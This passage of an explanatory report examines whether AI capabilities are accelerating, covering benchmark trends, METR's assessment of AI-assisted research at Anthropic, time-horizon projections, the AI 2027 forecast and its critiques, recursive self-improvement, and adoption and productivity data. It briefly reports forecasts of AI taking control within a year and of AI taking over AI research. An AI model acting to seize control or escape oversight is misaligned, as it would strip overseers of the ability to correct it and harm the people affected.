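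WeirdML was the exception, showing no acceleration. It gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that developers have not focused on in training. But Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, which may be too little to detect an acceleration.

As a simple further check, the table uses Epoch AI's scores up to August 2026 to compare record-setting models at the start and end of each period. The second row uses only models that do not reason at length, so it overlaps with the third.

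| Period | Models | Gain in ECI | Points per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 – February 2024 | GPT-4 to Claude 3 Opus | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| February 2024 – February 2025 | Claude 3 Opus to GPT-4.5 | 11.1 | 11 |
| September 2024 – August 2025 | o1-mini to GPT-5 | 13.4 | 15 |
| August 2025 – June 2026 | GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5 | 12.5 | 15 |

AI capabilities improved at the same rate in both halves of the reasoning era. Under second-order growth, the rate should have been higher in the second half. By mid-August 2026, no public model in Epoch AI's data had beaten Claude Fable 5, so the record was two points below the trend line, though still within the expected range.

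The table also gives some reason to doubt that reasoning models caused the whole speed-up. The average of 6 points a year for other models combines a nearly flat year with a year of rapid progress, much of it before September 2024. GPT-4's score is uncertain by about five points either way, so the first year may look flat partly because of error in that score. But if progress did speed up in early 2024, something other than reasoning models must have started the speed-up.

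### A second speed-up at Anthropic?

The best evidence for a continuing rise comes from models the public could not yet use. Anthropic let METR examine its internal data between August and October 2026. METR concluded that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). On Anthropic's version of the ECI, progress had been 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR's overall range, which allows for more kinds of error, is 1.3 to 3.

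The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks the unreleased models matter a great deal because they continue along the faster trend. From the public models alone, one could argue that Anthropic made a single jump with its Mythos model and otherwise kept its old pace.

Anthropic's acceleration is compatible with a constant rate of improvement across the industry. In Epoch AI's data, the company's best public score rose by about 13 points a year from the release of Claude 3 Opus to September 2025. It then rose by 22 points a year until June 2026, or 18 if the period runs to mid-August. But Anthropic was about three points behind OpenAI in October 2025, so part of its faster progress was catching up. Companies could also have already built models that score higher than the best public ones.

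Outsiders cannot properly check METR's conclusion, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. METR also warns that its measure covers tasks that are easy to grade, and that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later change in pace look bigger.

### Acceleration depends on the scale

The ECI has no natural unit. In *General capability*, Lewis (2026) argues that an extra degree Celsius means the same increase at any temperature, but nobody has shown that an extra point of AI capability means the same improvement at every level. Without a scale that has this property, Lewis argues, one can't say whether AI is improving exponentially or slowing down.

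Any formula that keeps the models in the same order gives an equally valid ranking. The next table shows the trend for reasoning models on three scales.

| Scale | September 2024 | September 2025 | September 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECI | 137 | 151 | 166 | Linear |
| A score, x, that doubles every 14 points | 1 | 2 | 4 | Exponential |
| 2 to the power of x | 2 | 4 | 16 | Double exponential |

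The ECI's formula gives some reason to prefer the exponential version. Adding a point to a model's ability multiplies its odds of success on a given question by the same factor, whatever its starting score. The ECI is therefore a logarithmic scale, like Elo ratings in chess, and a straight line on it means the odds grow exponentially. By that standard, the change in 2024 was a jump from one exponential to a faster one. But this assumes that a model's chance of success follows the particular S-curve in the formula.

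A sudden break in the curve is more meaningful than a gradual bend, because a smooth change of scale can straighten the bend but can't remove the break or change its date. With only a few dozen noisy scores, however, the two are hard to tell apart.

Time horizons are measured in hours of human work, so a doubling is well defined. But the scale problem still applies when people treat a longer horizon as a measure of general ability, because Nguyen and Fithian found that multiplying the horizon by the same factor can be much harder in some cases than in others.

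### Orban's "jolts"

Some claims of acceleration use a definition that ordinary exponential growth also meets. In *Jolting Technologies*, Orban (2025) proposes that AI capability is growing superexponentially, and defines this as a positive third derivative. If C(t) is capability, the first derivative is the speed of improvement, the second is the acceleration, and the third, which Orban calls the jolt, is the rate at which the acceleration changes. Orban divides the third derivative by C to get a "jolt magnitude" and treats a lasting positive value as evidence of a jolt.

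For an exponential, C = exp(kt), the third derivative is k³ exp(kt). Orban's jolt magnitude is k³, which is always positive, even though the growth rate never changes. Growth slower than exponential can also pass the test. If C = t³, the third derivative is always 6, but the growth rate is 3/t, which keeps falling.

The growth rate, g = C′/C, changes as follows:

dg/dt = C″/C − (C′/C)²

The growth rate C′/C rises only when C × C″ is greater than (C′)². This condition does not involve the third derivative, or jolt. Orban concedes that a positive jolt does not guarantee shrinking doubling times, but still uses it as the criterion for detecting superexponential growth.

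Third derivatives are also hard to measure. If each measurement has an independent error, taking differences three times makes the error about 4.5 times as large. Testing whether a logarithmic plot bends upward requires taking differences only twice, which makes the error about 2.4 times as large.

Orban tested the proposed detector only on simulated data. When there was little noise, it found 95 percent of the simulated jolts, with a false alarm rate of 5 percent. When there was a lot of noise, it found 85 percent, with a false alarm rate of 15 percent. At the higher false alarm rate, a search through 20 AI tests without any jolts would produce about three false alarms. Orban says a test on real AI data must wait for longer records, so the paper gives no evidence about whether AI progress is accelerating.

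### From computation to capability

AI capability can speed up even when hardware does not, because better training methods achieve more with the same computation. Researchers often combine the two as effective computation:

effective computation = training computation × algorithmic efficiency

In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), Ho and colleagues estimated that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year, so a developer can match last year's results with a sixth of the computation. If training computation grows fourfold a year, effective computation, the product of the two, grows 24-fold, and algorithms account for 56 percent of that growth on a logarithmic scale. If algorithmic progress doubled to 12-fold a year, effective computation would grow 48-fold, even with training computation still growing fourfold.

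Training computation may matter even less than these numbers suggest. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress has been the main source of recent growth in capabilities. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations. Kaplan still describes computation as perhaps the most important resource for AI research, since researchers also need it to run experiments.

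IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reports figures from Kaplan that show how much reinforcement learning has contributed. In pretraining, the first stage, developers train a model to predict large amounts of text. Its prediction error, or loss, measures how well it has learned.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Score on Anthropic's version of the ECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
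| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

OpenAI's o3 predicts text hardly any better than GPT-4o but scores 22 points higher, or about 19 months of progress at 14 points a year. GPT-4.5 predicts text much better than either but scores well below o3. Three versions of Claude Sonnet with almost the same loss scored 130, then 133, then 140.

Part of the recent speed-up may be temporary, because reinforcement learning and the long chains of reasoning it encourages both use computation. Suppose a company starts by using 1 percent of its training computation for reinforcement learning, then increases that amount tenfold a year while the total grows fourfold. After five years, reinforcement learning takes up nearly all of the computation and can't grow faster than the total.

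This would not explain the more recent acceleration at Anthropic if METR is right about its cause. METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training computation, AP reported. According to Infobae, METR attributes about 80 percent of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, but considers that number very uncertain. Staff told METR that AI mostly assists researchers and seldom does research alone. In informal polls, employees estimated that the latest model made them up to 12 times as fast. METR gave these estimates little weight, partly because faster individuals do not speed up the whole company by the same factor.

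If AI is speeding up AI research, it adds to the resources, N, that determine the growth rate in Kurzweil's model. Better AI systems would then raise the growth rate even without more spending or researchers. METR saw no major obstacle to further progress over the next 12 months, but it changed its mind about possible bottlenecks several times during the review and expressed no confidence in that conclusion.

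## What would a rising growth rate predict for AI capabilities?

If time horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, the best AI models will have a horizon of a full working year by about September 2028. A rising growth rate could bring that date forward by several months, and the dates for longer tasks by more than a year. The size of the change depends mostly on how quickly the growth rate rises, which is not yet clear from the measurements.

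### Projections from a 27-hour horizon

The table starts from the 27-hour horizon that Kinniment and colleagues reported in November 2026. A person works about 2,000 hours a year, so 200,000 hours is about 100 years of work for one person.

| Assumption | Months to 2,000 hours | Months to 200,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling time returns to its long-run average of 196 days | 40 | 83 |
| Each doubling takes 10% longer than the last | 29 | 87 |
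| Doubling time stays at 3.6 months | 22 | 46 |
| Growth rate rises 1.2% a year, as on Kurzweil's curve | 22 | 45 |
| Growth rate doubles every ten years | 21 | 41 |
| Growth rate doubles every two years | 17 | 29 |
| Each doubling takes 10% less time than the last | 17 | 27 |
| Growth rate doubles every year | 14 | 23 |

Acceleration at the pace of Kurzweil's historical curve would hardly change the dates, because that curve's growth rate takes 57 years to double. If each doubling instead takes 10 percent less time than the one before, the dates change a lot, and the formula reaches infinity after 36 months, in November 2029. A growth rate that doubles every two years gives almost the same dates but never reaches infinity, so the timing of these thresholds depends much more on how fast the growth rate rises than on whether the formula reaches infinity.

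Past data are a poor guide to that speed. The rise from about one hour to 27 hours took 20 months. It would have taken 17 months at a constant 3.6 months per doubling, and 23 months if each doubling had taken 10 percent less time than the one before, ending at 3.6 months. The actual time is halfway between the two, so it doesn't favor either pattern.

The choice of test tasks can matter nearly as much as the acceleration. When METR changed its set of tasks in January 2026, its estimate of the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. The new tasks lowered the estimated horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35 and 57 percent and raised GPT-5's by 55 percent. A horizon of 27 hours would grow to 2,000 hours in 22 months at the slower rate and 18 months at the faster one. That four-month difference is nearly as large as the effect of the 10 percent rule.

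New measurements will take time to distinguish the curves. After one year, a constant growth rate gives a horizon of about 270 hours and the 10 percent rule gives about 390, a gap that measurement noise could easily hide. After two years, the horizons are 2,700 and 37,000 hours. So by the time the difference is obvious, models on the faster curve would already have horizons longer than one year. Nobody can time people on century-long tasks, so the highest threshold is more an extrapolation than something researchers could measure.

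### The AI 2027 forecast

The best-known forecast to use the 10 percent rule accompanied *AI 2027*, a scenario from April 2025 in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. In the forecast, Lifland and Jurkovic estimated when a company would have a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any coding task as well as the company's best engineer and 30 times as fast as that engineer. The company must also be able to run 30 copies for every human engineer with 5 percent of its computing power.

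The simpler of their two methods extrapolates the length of task that models complete 80 percent of the time, which was 15 minutes in March 2025. Lifland thought that length would have to reach ten working years on METR's tasks for a model to be a superhuman coder, partly because real projects give less feedback than tests do. Jurkovic thought six weeks would be enough.

At a constant 4.5 months per doubling, models would reach Lifland's threshold in 73 months and Jurkovic's in 45. Under the 10 percent rule, they would take 37 and 29 months. The higher the threshold a forecaster sets, the more the forecast depends on the rule.

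AI's help with AI research is the forecast's second source of acceleration. Lifland expected superhuman coders to multiply the pace of algorithmic progress by 8.5, and the model raised the pace gradually toward that level. A programming error made the pace rise too early, so halfway to superhuman coders, research ran 3.06 times as fast instead of the intended 1.87. Fixing this error alone delayed the median forecast by nine months.

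Lifland's median date for this method moved by more than two years in all.

| Version | Median date for a superhuman coder |
|---|---|
| Original, April 2025 | August 2027 |
| Revised, May 2025 | February 2029 |
| With all later corrections | November 2029 |

The largest change in May 2025 was 13 months and came from a better treatment of diminishing returns to research. The forecasters then replaced the model with AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), which put the full automation of coding about three to five years later than before, largely because they expected AI to help less along the way.

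METR's figures now allow a rough test of the original curves. They show the time horizon rising about 27-fold over the 20 months to November 2026, compared with 22-fold under a constant doubling time of 4.5 months and 48-fold under the 10 percent rule. This favors the constant rate only weakly, because METR changed its tasks during that period. Naam finds a much larger shortfall against the AI 2027 scenario in real work at OpenAI between June and October 2026.

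### Must time horizons become infinite?

Titotal objected that the forecasters had no good reason to choose this curve. A recent speed-up might suggest faster-than-exponential growth, but many curves grow that way and most have no singularity. Lifland and Jurkovic had argued that going from one-month tasks to two-month tasks requires less new skill than going from one day to two. Under their rule, the later step takes about 64 percent as long as the earlier one. Titotal doubted that this holds for AI models, because they learn from examples and there are many more examples of short tasks than of long ones.

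AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* conceded that the original reasoning was underdeveloped and that the recent speed-up was not strong evidence. It nevertheless concluded that superexponential growth should have been given a higher probability than the original 45 percent, for two reasons.

One reason to expect time horizons to grow faster than exponentially is how they are defined. A task's length is the time people need to do it, so an AI that outperforms people at every length has an infinite horizon. If a finite amount of progress can produce such an AI, horizons must at some point grow faster than exponentially. The second reason is that long tasks depend mostly on general skills, such as planning, dividing up work and noticing mistakes, while short tasks depend more on specialized knowledge. An AI that gets better at planning can use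 that skill repeatedly within a long project, so later doublings of the horizon should be easier.

The first argument shows that growth must eventually become superexponential if such an AI arrives, but not when this would begin or how strong the effect would be. It also holds only if the AI succeeds at least 80 percent of the time on tasks of any length. AI Futures Project considers this likely but accepts that success might fall below 80 percent on extremely long tasks, which would leave the horizon finite.

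A physicist commenting on the AI Futures Project blog pointed out that a superhuman AI needs only a time horizon longer than one person could manage in a lifetime. A 40-year career is about 80,000 hours. At a constant doubling time of 3.6 months, models would reach that horizon in 42 months, by the middle of 2030, so very capable AI could arrive soon without superexponential growth.

The reply is more convincing on titotal's point that the date of infinity does not depend on the starting horizon. AI Futures Project says the ease of a doubling should depend on the horizon a model has reached, not on the calendar. A model that starts lower should therefore also start with a longer doubling time. This makes the curve consistent, but the date of the singularity still depends on a number that nobody has measured:

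time to infinity = t₁ / (1 − d)

Here t₁ is the current doubling time and d is the ratio of each doubling time to the one before, so the 10 percent rule means d = 0.9. Lifland tried to estimate d by judging how hard different kinds of coding project are. Comparing tasks of hours with tasks of weeks gave 0.93, and comparing weeks with years gave 0.7. With a current doubling time of 3.6 months, growth would reach infinity in 51 months if d is 0.93 and in 12 months if d is 0.7. Lifland thought 0.7 was too aggressive and settled on a median of 0.92 for the new model, which gives 45 months.

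These dates assume steady growth in effective computation. The model ties each doubling of the horizon to an increase in effective computation, so horizons would grow even faster if AI sped up research.

### When does AI research speed itself up?

Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, describes recursive self-improvement (RSI), the feedback loop behind such forecasts. If a company hands much of its coding and experimentation to its AI, the next model arrives sooner. That model does more of the work, so the one after it arrives sooner still.

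This conclusion holds only if each improvement adds more to research than it takes away by using up the easier ideas, a condition that popular accounts usually leave out. Bloom and colleagues' formula for the growth rate, αA^(−β)S, makes the condition precise. A is the efficiency of AI software, S is research effort, and a higher β means that the easier ideas run out faster.

Software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. If those AI researchers do all the research, S is proportional to A, and the growth rate becomes proportional to A^(1−β), which rises with A if β is below 1.

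The same condition is easier to interpret in terms of the return to research, r = 1/β, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research ever done doubles. Growth accelerates if r is above 1.

| Return to research, r | Time for each doubling compared with the last | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Twice as long | Slows down |
| 1 | The same | Exponential |
| 1.18 | 10% shorter | Reaches infinity at a definite date |
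| 2 | 29% shorter | Reaches infinity sooner |
| 5 | 43% shorter | Reaches infinity sooner still |

The 10 percent rule therefore corresponds to a return only slightly above 1, at least if time horizons double whenever software efficiency does. If the return is below 1, progress slows unless companies keep adding chips or people.

Growth can accelerate even if ideas get harder to find. Bloom and colleagues' estimate of β for computer chips, 0.2, implies a return of 5. People, rather than better chips, did most of the research, and their effort grew by only 7 percent a year, so growth in chip density did not accelerate. The estimate does not carry over to AI software, where easy gains may run out faster or slower than in chips.

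The best evidence that the loop has begun is the recent doubling of Anthropic's pace, which METR attributed mostly to AI's help with research. Rodriguez reports that a hiring spree, new data or a research breakthrough could have started the speed-up, but METR did not think these could explain why it has lasted. The speed-up was also larger than some well-informed forecasts. According to Mowshowitz, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

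The Indian Express article *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic staff said the newest internal model increased their productivity about twice as much as Claude Mythos 5 had a few months earlier. METR also saw signs that AI working without people would soon contribute more.

None of this establishes that the return is above 1. A company that adopts a powerful new tool can move to a faster but constant pace, and a single comparison of two periods cannot distinguish that from a loop that keeps accelerating. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, even for those who had seen it.

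### Bottlenecks

Research also involves work other than coding, and Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher giving a personal view, considered what happens if that work is a strict bottleneck. Suppose researchers spend half their time coding and half on everything else, and every project needs both in fixed proportions. If coding became instantaneous, they could finish at most twice as many projects. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions, and a strict bottleneck is an extreme case, since researchers can often change their methods to use more of whatever work has become faster.

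OpenAI's agents help much more with some tasks than with others. In October 2026, they succeeded in 79 percent of attempts to monitor training runs, 35 percent of attempts to launch them and 25 percent of attempts to write the code that runs finished models for users. OpenAI also asked its researchers how much of their team's computing power they would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months, and the median answer was 30 percent. When a separate question asked about giving up staff instead, the median was 40 percent. These are large sacrifices, but they suggest a much smaller gain than the 12-fold increase in productivity that Anthropic's staff reported.

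Judgment may be another bottleneck. Newsroom America notes that reinforcement learning is harder to apply to decisions that take a long time to prove right or wrong, such as choosing a new research direction.

Computation limits AI research because most ideas have to be tested in experiments. For this reason, Lifland and Jurkovic guessed that making researchers 50 percent more productive might speed up algorithmic progress by only 15 percent. This implies that the pace rises roughly as productivity to the power 0.34, so a 12-fold gain in productivity would make algorithmic progress 2.4 times as fast. If algorithms account for half of AI progress, as their forecast assumed for 2024, overall progress would be about 1.7 times as fast. This is close to METR's estimate for Anthropic, so the large gains that staff reported are compatible with a much smaller change in overall pace.

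Such a bottleneck also raises the return r needed for acceleration. If computation for experiments stays fixed, research effort grows only as A^0.34, and r must exceed about 2.9 instead of 1. A return of 2 would produce runaway growth in the earlier table but a slowdown here. More chips would allow faster progress, but the pace would again depend on how quickly companies can pay for and build them. Lifland and Jurkovic assumed that growth in training computation would halve from 2029 because companies would struggle to keep raising their spending.

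The temporary boost from reinforcement learning could end even sooner. *METR Time Horizons* predicted in early 2026 that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of computing. Growth had not slowed by November 2026, when time horizons were still increasing about tenfold a year.

### Forecasts in late 2026

METR's findings at Anthropic led many forecasters to expect faster progress. In *As AI bubble talk grows, Dwarkesh Patel predicts recursive self-improvement*, Buntz reports that Patel, a podcaster, said on November 13 that AI as good as the best human AI researchers is at most a couple of years away and possibly only a couple of months. The Long Game's *Dwarkesh Patel on the World After AI’s Next Leap* also quotes his prediction that AI will at least match the best human experts in every field by 2030.

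Others expect faster change. Mowshowitz reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano sees a possibility of AI taking control within 6 to 12 months. He also reports that the AI Futures Project now thinks it more likely than not that a superintelligence able to automate AI research fully will exist in 2027. Mowshowitz himself puts the chance somewhat below 50 percent. The group's views have changed a great deal in both directions, since a year earlier it had postponed its forecast date for automated coding by years.

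The researcher Ege Erdil said on Patel's podcast in April 2025, well before METR's findings, that full automation was probably decades away. Erdil also doubted that software research alone could set off an intelligence explosion.

These forecasts concern different milestones, so their dates are not directly comparable. Patel's forecast for 2030 does not need a rising growth rate, provided that time horizons measure real ability well, because a constant rate already gives a career-long horizon that year. The forecasts for 2027 need AI to speed up research dramatically, and so raise the growth rate, unless a two-month horizon is enough to automate research. At a constant rate, 13 months of growth would take the horizon from 27 hours to only about 330 hours, or two months of work.

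### Two hyperbolas that stopped early

World population and the world economy once seemed to be heading for infinity because of similar feedback loops. The population forecast is the one that Heinz von Foerster and two co-authors published in 1960. Scott Alexander's essay *1960: The Year The Singularity Was Cancelled* explains the mechanism behind it. More people make more discoveries, discoveries let the land support more people, and so population grows faster as it gets larger. In the simplest version, the growth rate is proportional to population, P:

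dP/dt = kP²

P = 1 / (k(t* − t))

Population then doubles every time the period left before t* halves. There were 3 billion people at the start of 1960. With t* on 13 November 2026, the population should have reached 6 billion in 1993, 12 billion in 2010 and 50 billion in November 2022. It was actually 8 billion in November 2022 and slightly more when t* passed.

Von Foerster meant the exact date mostly as a joke, and nobody expected an infinite population. If a population can at most double in a 25-year generation, it could not have followed the curve past about 1976, when the curve's doubling time fell below 25 years. The curve actually failed about 15 years earlier, because people began to have fewer children than they could feed.

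The world economy followed a similar course. For most of history its doubling time kept falling, on a trend that would have reached infinite output in the early twenty-first century, but it stopped falling around 1960. Alexander attributes this to population too, because population growth had driven growth in discoveries. Machines could replace workers on farms and in factories, but they could not invent anything. Alexander calls the argument very speculative, and it relies on rough estimates of output in the distant past.

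The economist David Roodman built a more careful model in 2020, fitting a hyperbolic curve with random shocks to estimates of world output since 10,000 BC. In its median path, output becomes infinite in 2047. Because the model includes shocks, a few slow decades would not refute it, which also makes it difficult to test within a lifetime.

These cases show that a curve can fit centuries of data and still fail when one step in the feedback loop changes. AI forecasters have only a few years of data, and the loop behind AI progress could weaken at several steps. Companies have to turn revenue into chips, chips into useful experiments, and experiments into better models. Alexander thinks AI could restore hyperbolic growth by turning money into researchers again, but only if more money keeps buying faster research. A second AI assistant may add less to a researcher's output than the first did.

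However, the failures do not show that AI progress will stop accelerating before it has large effects. Population growth stopped following the curve when the predicted doubling time was still 33 years, and the length of a human generation meant it could not have fallen much further. By contrast, AI companies can copy a model in moments and train a new one within months. Under the 10 percent rule, the doubling time would fall to one month in early 2029, when models would have a time horizon of about 60 working years. Even if growth stopped following the curve then, AI would already be able to do projects longer than a human career.

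## Would AI also spread through society faster?

People are adopting AI quickly, and some kinds of use are still speeding up. But the share of people who use AI cannot grow at a rising rate for much longer, because by some counts it is already above half in the United States. If AI capabilities improve faster, the effect will have to come mostly from existing users using AI more rather than from new users. So far, economic growth has not sped up.

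### Arrival, uptake and depth

Technology can spread faster in three ways. It can reach a country sooner after its invention, more people can take it up each year, or each user can rely on it more.

In 2010 the economists Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn studied how 15 technologies had spread to 166 countries over the previous two centuries. They estimated that a technology reached a country an average of 45 years after its invention, and that newer technologies arrived sooner than older ones. Later, Comin and Martí Mestieri found that poor countries had been catching up with rich ones in how soon they got new technologies, but falling further behind in how intensively they used them. They estimated that this gap in use explains why incomes kept diverging in the twentieth century.

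People in most countries can use a new chatbot on the day it is released, but uptake is uneven. USAFacts' *How many Americans are using AI* reports that in June 2025, 40 percent of American households with incomes under $25,000 had recently used AI, compared with 77 percent of those with incomes of at least $150,000.

Most use was also still shallow in March 2026. In a poll that month, half of American adults said they had used an AI service in the past week, according to Ipsos' *Half of Americans report using AI services* (2026). But 62.5 percent of these users had given AI only one or two short tasks on their busiest day, and about 6 percent had used it heavily, according to Antena 3's *AI a preluat o parte din muncă*. Only 8 percent had used an AI agent.

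### Why the growth rate of adoption falls

The share of people who use a technology usually follows an S-curve, because users spread it to others until few people remain who have not tried it. The simplest formula makes the number of new users proportional both to existing users and to the people still left to join:

dp/dt = kp(1 − p/K)

Here p is the share of people who use the technology, K is the ceiling, and k is the growth rate at the very beginning. Dividing by p gives the growth rate:

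g = k(1 − p/K)

Adoption's growth rate falls from the start and has halved by the time adoption reaches half its ceiling. The number of people joining each month peaks at that same point, so adoption can seem explosive even though its growth rate is falling fastest then.

Better or cheaper AI can raise k, and it can raise the ceiling K to at most 100 percent of the population. But if k doubles while the share of people using AI rises from 50 to 90 percent, with K at 100 percent, the growth rate still falls by 60 percent. More computing capacity cannot prevent this slowdown for long.

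The total amount of AI use has no such ceiling:

total use = number of users × use per user

Each person's use of AI can keep rising after nearly everyone has adopted it, especially if people run many agents at once, but the supply of chips limits how many agents can run.

### Which kinds of use are speeding up?

The table combines surveys with counts of scientific papers. The figures for ChatGPT come from Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), those for weekly use from SSRS (2026), and those for use at work from NORC. The figures for use on at least six days a week come from Edelman's *Near-daily AI use among US adults has more than doubled*. The counts of preprints, which are papers that researchers post online before peer review, come from Abrishami's *In August, 25% of math preprints acknowledged AI use*. The last three rows cover all submissions to arXiv, a large preprint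 archive, as reported by RMF24's *Upadek cennego archiwum. Naukowcy tracą kontrolę na rzecz AI?* and The Insider.

| Measure | Period | Change | Doubling time at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| American adults who use ChatGPT | 2024–2025 | 23% to 34% | 1.8 years |
| American adults who use ChatGPT | 2025–2026 | 34% to 44% | 2.7 years |
| American adults who use AI every week | February–May 2026 | 52% to 65% | 9 months |
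| American adults who use AI at least six days a week | March–August 2026 | 8% to 19% | 4 months |
| Daily AI use at work | Two surveys four months apart | 15% to 22% | 7 months |
| Mathematics preprints that acknowledge AI | April–August 2026 | 4% to 25% | 1.5 months |
| Papers sent to arXiv each September | 2016–2024 | 9,869 to 20,569 | 7.6 years |
| Papers sent to arXiv each September | 2024–2025 | 20,569 to 26,646 | 2.7 years |
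| Papers sent to arXiv each September | 2025–2026 | 26,646 to 40,363 | 1.7 years |

Only the ChatGPT and arXiv series have enough measurements to show whether growth is speeding up, and they point in opposite directions.

The share of Americans who use ChatGPT is growing more slowly, as expected on an S-curve. An S-curve drawn through the last three surveys levels off at 60 percent. That ceiling is very uncertain, because it would be 80 percent if the 2026 survey had found 46 percent instead of 44. ChatGPT also has more competition now, with 24 percent of adults using Google's Gemini.

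Weekly use of any AI service rose much faster in early 2026, but that pace can't last, because at 13 percentage points every three months, weekly use would pass 100 percent in early 2027. PPC Land reports that 78 percent of adults under 35 already used AI weekly in May, compared with 51 percent of those aged 55 and over, so most of the remaining growth has to come from older people.

The surveys also report different levels of use. In February 2026, Pew Research Center found that 49 percent of adults used chatbots at all, while SSRS found that 52 percent used them every week. The gap is wider for frequent use. Pew found that 24 percent used chatbots daily, but an Epoch AI poll a few weeks later found that only 8 percent used AI at least six days a week. A change from one survey to another therefore means little if the questions differ. Epoch AI's *Polling on AI usage* (2026) warns that even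 its own October poll may not be comparable with earlier ones, partly because the highest answer option is now "5 or more days".

Frequent use of AI has grown faster than weekly use, which suggests that depth of use is now increasing faster than the number of users. The most extreme case is OpenAI, where researchers' use of coding agents, measured at customer prices, has recently doubled about every month, according to Epoch AI. That pace would multiply it about 4,000-fold in a year, so it must slow down soon.

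### More papers

The arXiv figures show the clearest acceleration in the table. Submissions grew by about 10 percent a year between 2016 and 2024, then by 30 percent, then by 51 percent. According to arXiv, AI tools have removed the practical limit on how many papers one person can prepare.

As with the world's computing capacity, a changing mix of slow-growing and fast-growing parts could produce this pattern. If papers written without AI had kept growing by 10 percent a year, the number of papers beyond that trend would have nearly quadrupled, from about 4,100 in September 2025 to 15,700 in September 2026. This rough split attributes all growth above 10 percent to AI.

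More papers do not necessarily mean more knowledge. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, said a fairly small share of authors send many poor papers and take up much of the moderators' time. Because the moderators are volunteers whose numbers do not grow with computing capacity, arXiv has had to slow the growth in submissions. Since October 1, 2026, it has allowed each author only two a month.

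The rise in acknowledgments of AI in mathematics is also hard to interpret, because authors may be more honest about using AI as well as using it more. For *On AI statements in mathematics papers*, De Bie (2026) checked a week of new papers in two fields by hand, partly to remind authors of their duty to report their methods. In Abrishami's count, only 6 percent of preprints credited AI with a substantial contribution to the research, about a quarter of those that mentioned it. Even if AI's share of mathematics papers is growing very fast, it can double only twice more after reaching 25 percent. In biology, Abrishami found in *LLM use is acknowledged almost as often as specialized AI tools* that 17 percent of papers acknowledged using large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots.

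### Is the whole economy speeding up?

If AI and computing were transforming society at a rising rate, economic growth should eventually rise too. Nordhaus tested for this in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (drafted in 2015, revised in 2017), which defines a singularity as economic growth above 20 percent a year.

His model divides the economy's inputs into computing and everything else, which for simplicity he treats as labor. If α is the share of income that goes to the owners of computing, then:

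growth of output = α × growth of computing + (1 − α) × growth of labor

If computing grows by 50 percent a year and accounts for 5 percent of income, it adds 2.5 percentage points to economic growth. If the growth of computing doubles but its share of income halves, it still adds only 2.5 points. The effect of faster computing growth on the economy therefore depends on how its share of income changes.

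That depends in turn on the elasticity of substitution, a measure of how easily producers can replace labor with computing as computing gets cheaper. Computing's share rises toward 100 percent if the elasticity is above 1 and falls toward zero if it is below 1. In the second case, even extremely fast progress in computing eventually stops mattering to economic growth.

When the share approaches 100 percent, Nordhaus's model produces second-order growth. If computing technology improves at a constant rate h and people invest a fixed fraction of output, the growth rate of output becomes:

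g(t) = h + B exp(ht)

B is a constant that depends on the investment rate. Because computing produces more computing, the second part of the growth rate rises exponentially even though the technology improves at a constant rate. In a simulation with an elasticity of 1.25 and technology improving by 10 percent a year, growth takes off after about 70 years.

Nordhaus looked for signs of this in American data, most of which ended between 2012 and 2015.

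| What Nordhaus examined | What an approaching singularity would show | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer spending | A shift toward goods whose prices fall fastest | Negative: a slight shift away from them |
| Elasticity of substitution between capital and labor | A value above 1 | Ambiguous: about 1 |
| Productivity growth | A rising rate | Negative: it peaked in the 1950s |
| Capital's share of income | A rise | Positive, but it would not reach 80 percent until about 2100 |
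| Capital relative to output | An accelerating rise | Negative: a slow fall since 1960 |
| Information technology's share of all capital | A rise toward 100 percent | Positive, but more than a century away |
| Productivity outside information technology | Rapid growth, from improvements in computing that official statistics miss | Negative |

The consumer spending test is separate from the others because a shift in demand could speed up growth but could not produce a singularity. Four of the other six tests were negative or ambiguous, and Nordhaus concluded that the singularity was not near.

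The tests describe the economy before 2015 better than they rule out a later change. Nordhaus projected the two positive trends at a steady pace, but AI could speed them up. The elasticity could also change if AI can do whole jobs. Nordhaus points out that going from two pilots in a plane to one doubles labor productivity, but going from one to none makes it infinite.

Later figures still show no takeoff. *Halfway to the Singularity* reports that American productivity grew 112 percent between 1950 and 1984 but only 73 percent between 1985 and 2019, or roughly 2.2 and 1.6 percent a year. Between 2005 and 2019, it grew about 1.1 percent a year. In the third quarter of 2026, output per hour was 2.1 percent higher than a year earlier, according to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. That is faster than in the 2010s, but no faster than the average for 1950 to 1984 and at the low end of the range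 for the previous two years.

The income test has become somewhat more positive. International Business Times reported in December 2026 that employees' pay and benefits had fallen to 49.6 percent of national income, putting 2026 on track to be the first year below half since records began in 1929. But employees' share can fall for reasons other than computing. Nordhaus noted that housing and measurement problems might explain much of the earlier rise in capital's share.

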